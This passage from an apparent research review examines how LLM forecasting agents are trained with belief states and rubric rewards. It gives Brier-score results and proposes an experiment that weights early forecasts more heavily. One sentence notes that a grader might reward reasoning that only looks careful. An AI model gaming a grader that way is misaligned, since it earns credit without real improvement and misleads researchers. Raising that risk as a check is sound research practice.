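| With belief states, no training | 0.193 | – |
| After learning from example sessions | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric rewards, PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| After rubric rewards, GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |

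On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before the rubric rewards were introduced, but on ForecastBench nearly all of it came afterwards. The market price scored 0.134 on the Polymarket questions. Rubric training hardly changed how much the agent searched, at roughly 15 rounds of tool use per question in every case, but its written reasoning became 16% to 26% longer.

The forecasts generally improved from the first belief state to the last because the agent read more of what was already available. All the belief states belong to one research session, and the lead time hardly changes between them, so the improvement isn't evidence of good updating over time.

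These results probably reflect mostly short lead times, since the Polymarket questions come from six days and the ForecastBench ones had all resolved by September 16. But the method could be especially useful for early forecasts, where a single outcome is the weakest evidence of good or bad judgment. The grader might give high marks to reasoning that only looks careful, so researchers would need to check that high grades on early forecasts go with better Brier scores.

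### The missing experiment on early weights

None of these studies gives early forecasts more weight than late ones, and no published experiment appears to have done so. *AlphaBet* gives every date the same weight, so its results can't show whether a different weighting would have helped. Researchers could test this with few changes to its training set-up. They would train three versions of a model on the same events and dates, without a notebook and without dividing rewards by their standard deviation.

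| Version | Weight on early third of dates | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-weighted | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late-weighted | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Researchers should scale the weights so that every event counts equally, however many forecast dates it has. Otherwise, events with many dates would dominate the training. The version that gives later forecasts more weight controls for side effects of unequal weights, such as noisier learning, because its weights are as uneven as those of the version that gives early forecasts more weight. A fourth version, trained on one date from each of about four times as many events, would show whether adding dates for the same events helps more than adding new events.

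Each version should also be trained in two setups, one with a separate research budget for each date and one with a single budget shared across the whole event. Early weighting encourages a model to do more of its research early only if the budget is shared.

The main measure would be the Brier score of first forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, on events from after the training period. The score within three days of resolution would show what the early gain cost. The researchers should also record, for each lead time:

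- calibration and the share of correct top answers, to tell better judgment from mere caution
- the number of searches, and the results of swapping evidence between versions
- how often the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the answers
- the difference from the market price at the same moment

A final test would give every version the same poor starting forecasts, as *FutureSim* did, and measure how well each one corrects them. This would show whether giving early forecasts more weight in training makes a model worse at correcting poor forecasts, even if it improves its first forecasts.

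Resolved events and a frozen archive are better than a live system for training early judgment. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that stores a model's forecasts, waits for the outcomes and then trains the model on them. Three agents improved over successive rounds. But in its first 30 days, such a system can't reward any forecast made more than 30 days before the outcome, so the first rounds train only short-range forecasting.

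The other difficulty is that outcomes are noisy training targets for early dates. Another version could use later market prices as those targets instead, an idea taken from temporal-difference learning. The test would still have to use outcomes, because scoring against prices would give a model credit for learning the market's mistakes.

The test would need more events than *AlphaBet*'s 230. If the difference between two versions' scores on a first forecast has a standard deviation of 0.2, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02 would require (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 784 independent events. The researchers should also train each version several times. One 120-step run in *AlphaBet* took about 62 hours on 136 high-end processors, so three runs of each of the three weighted versions, with separate budgets only, would occupy the same machines for about 23 days.
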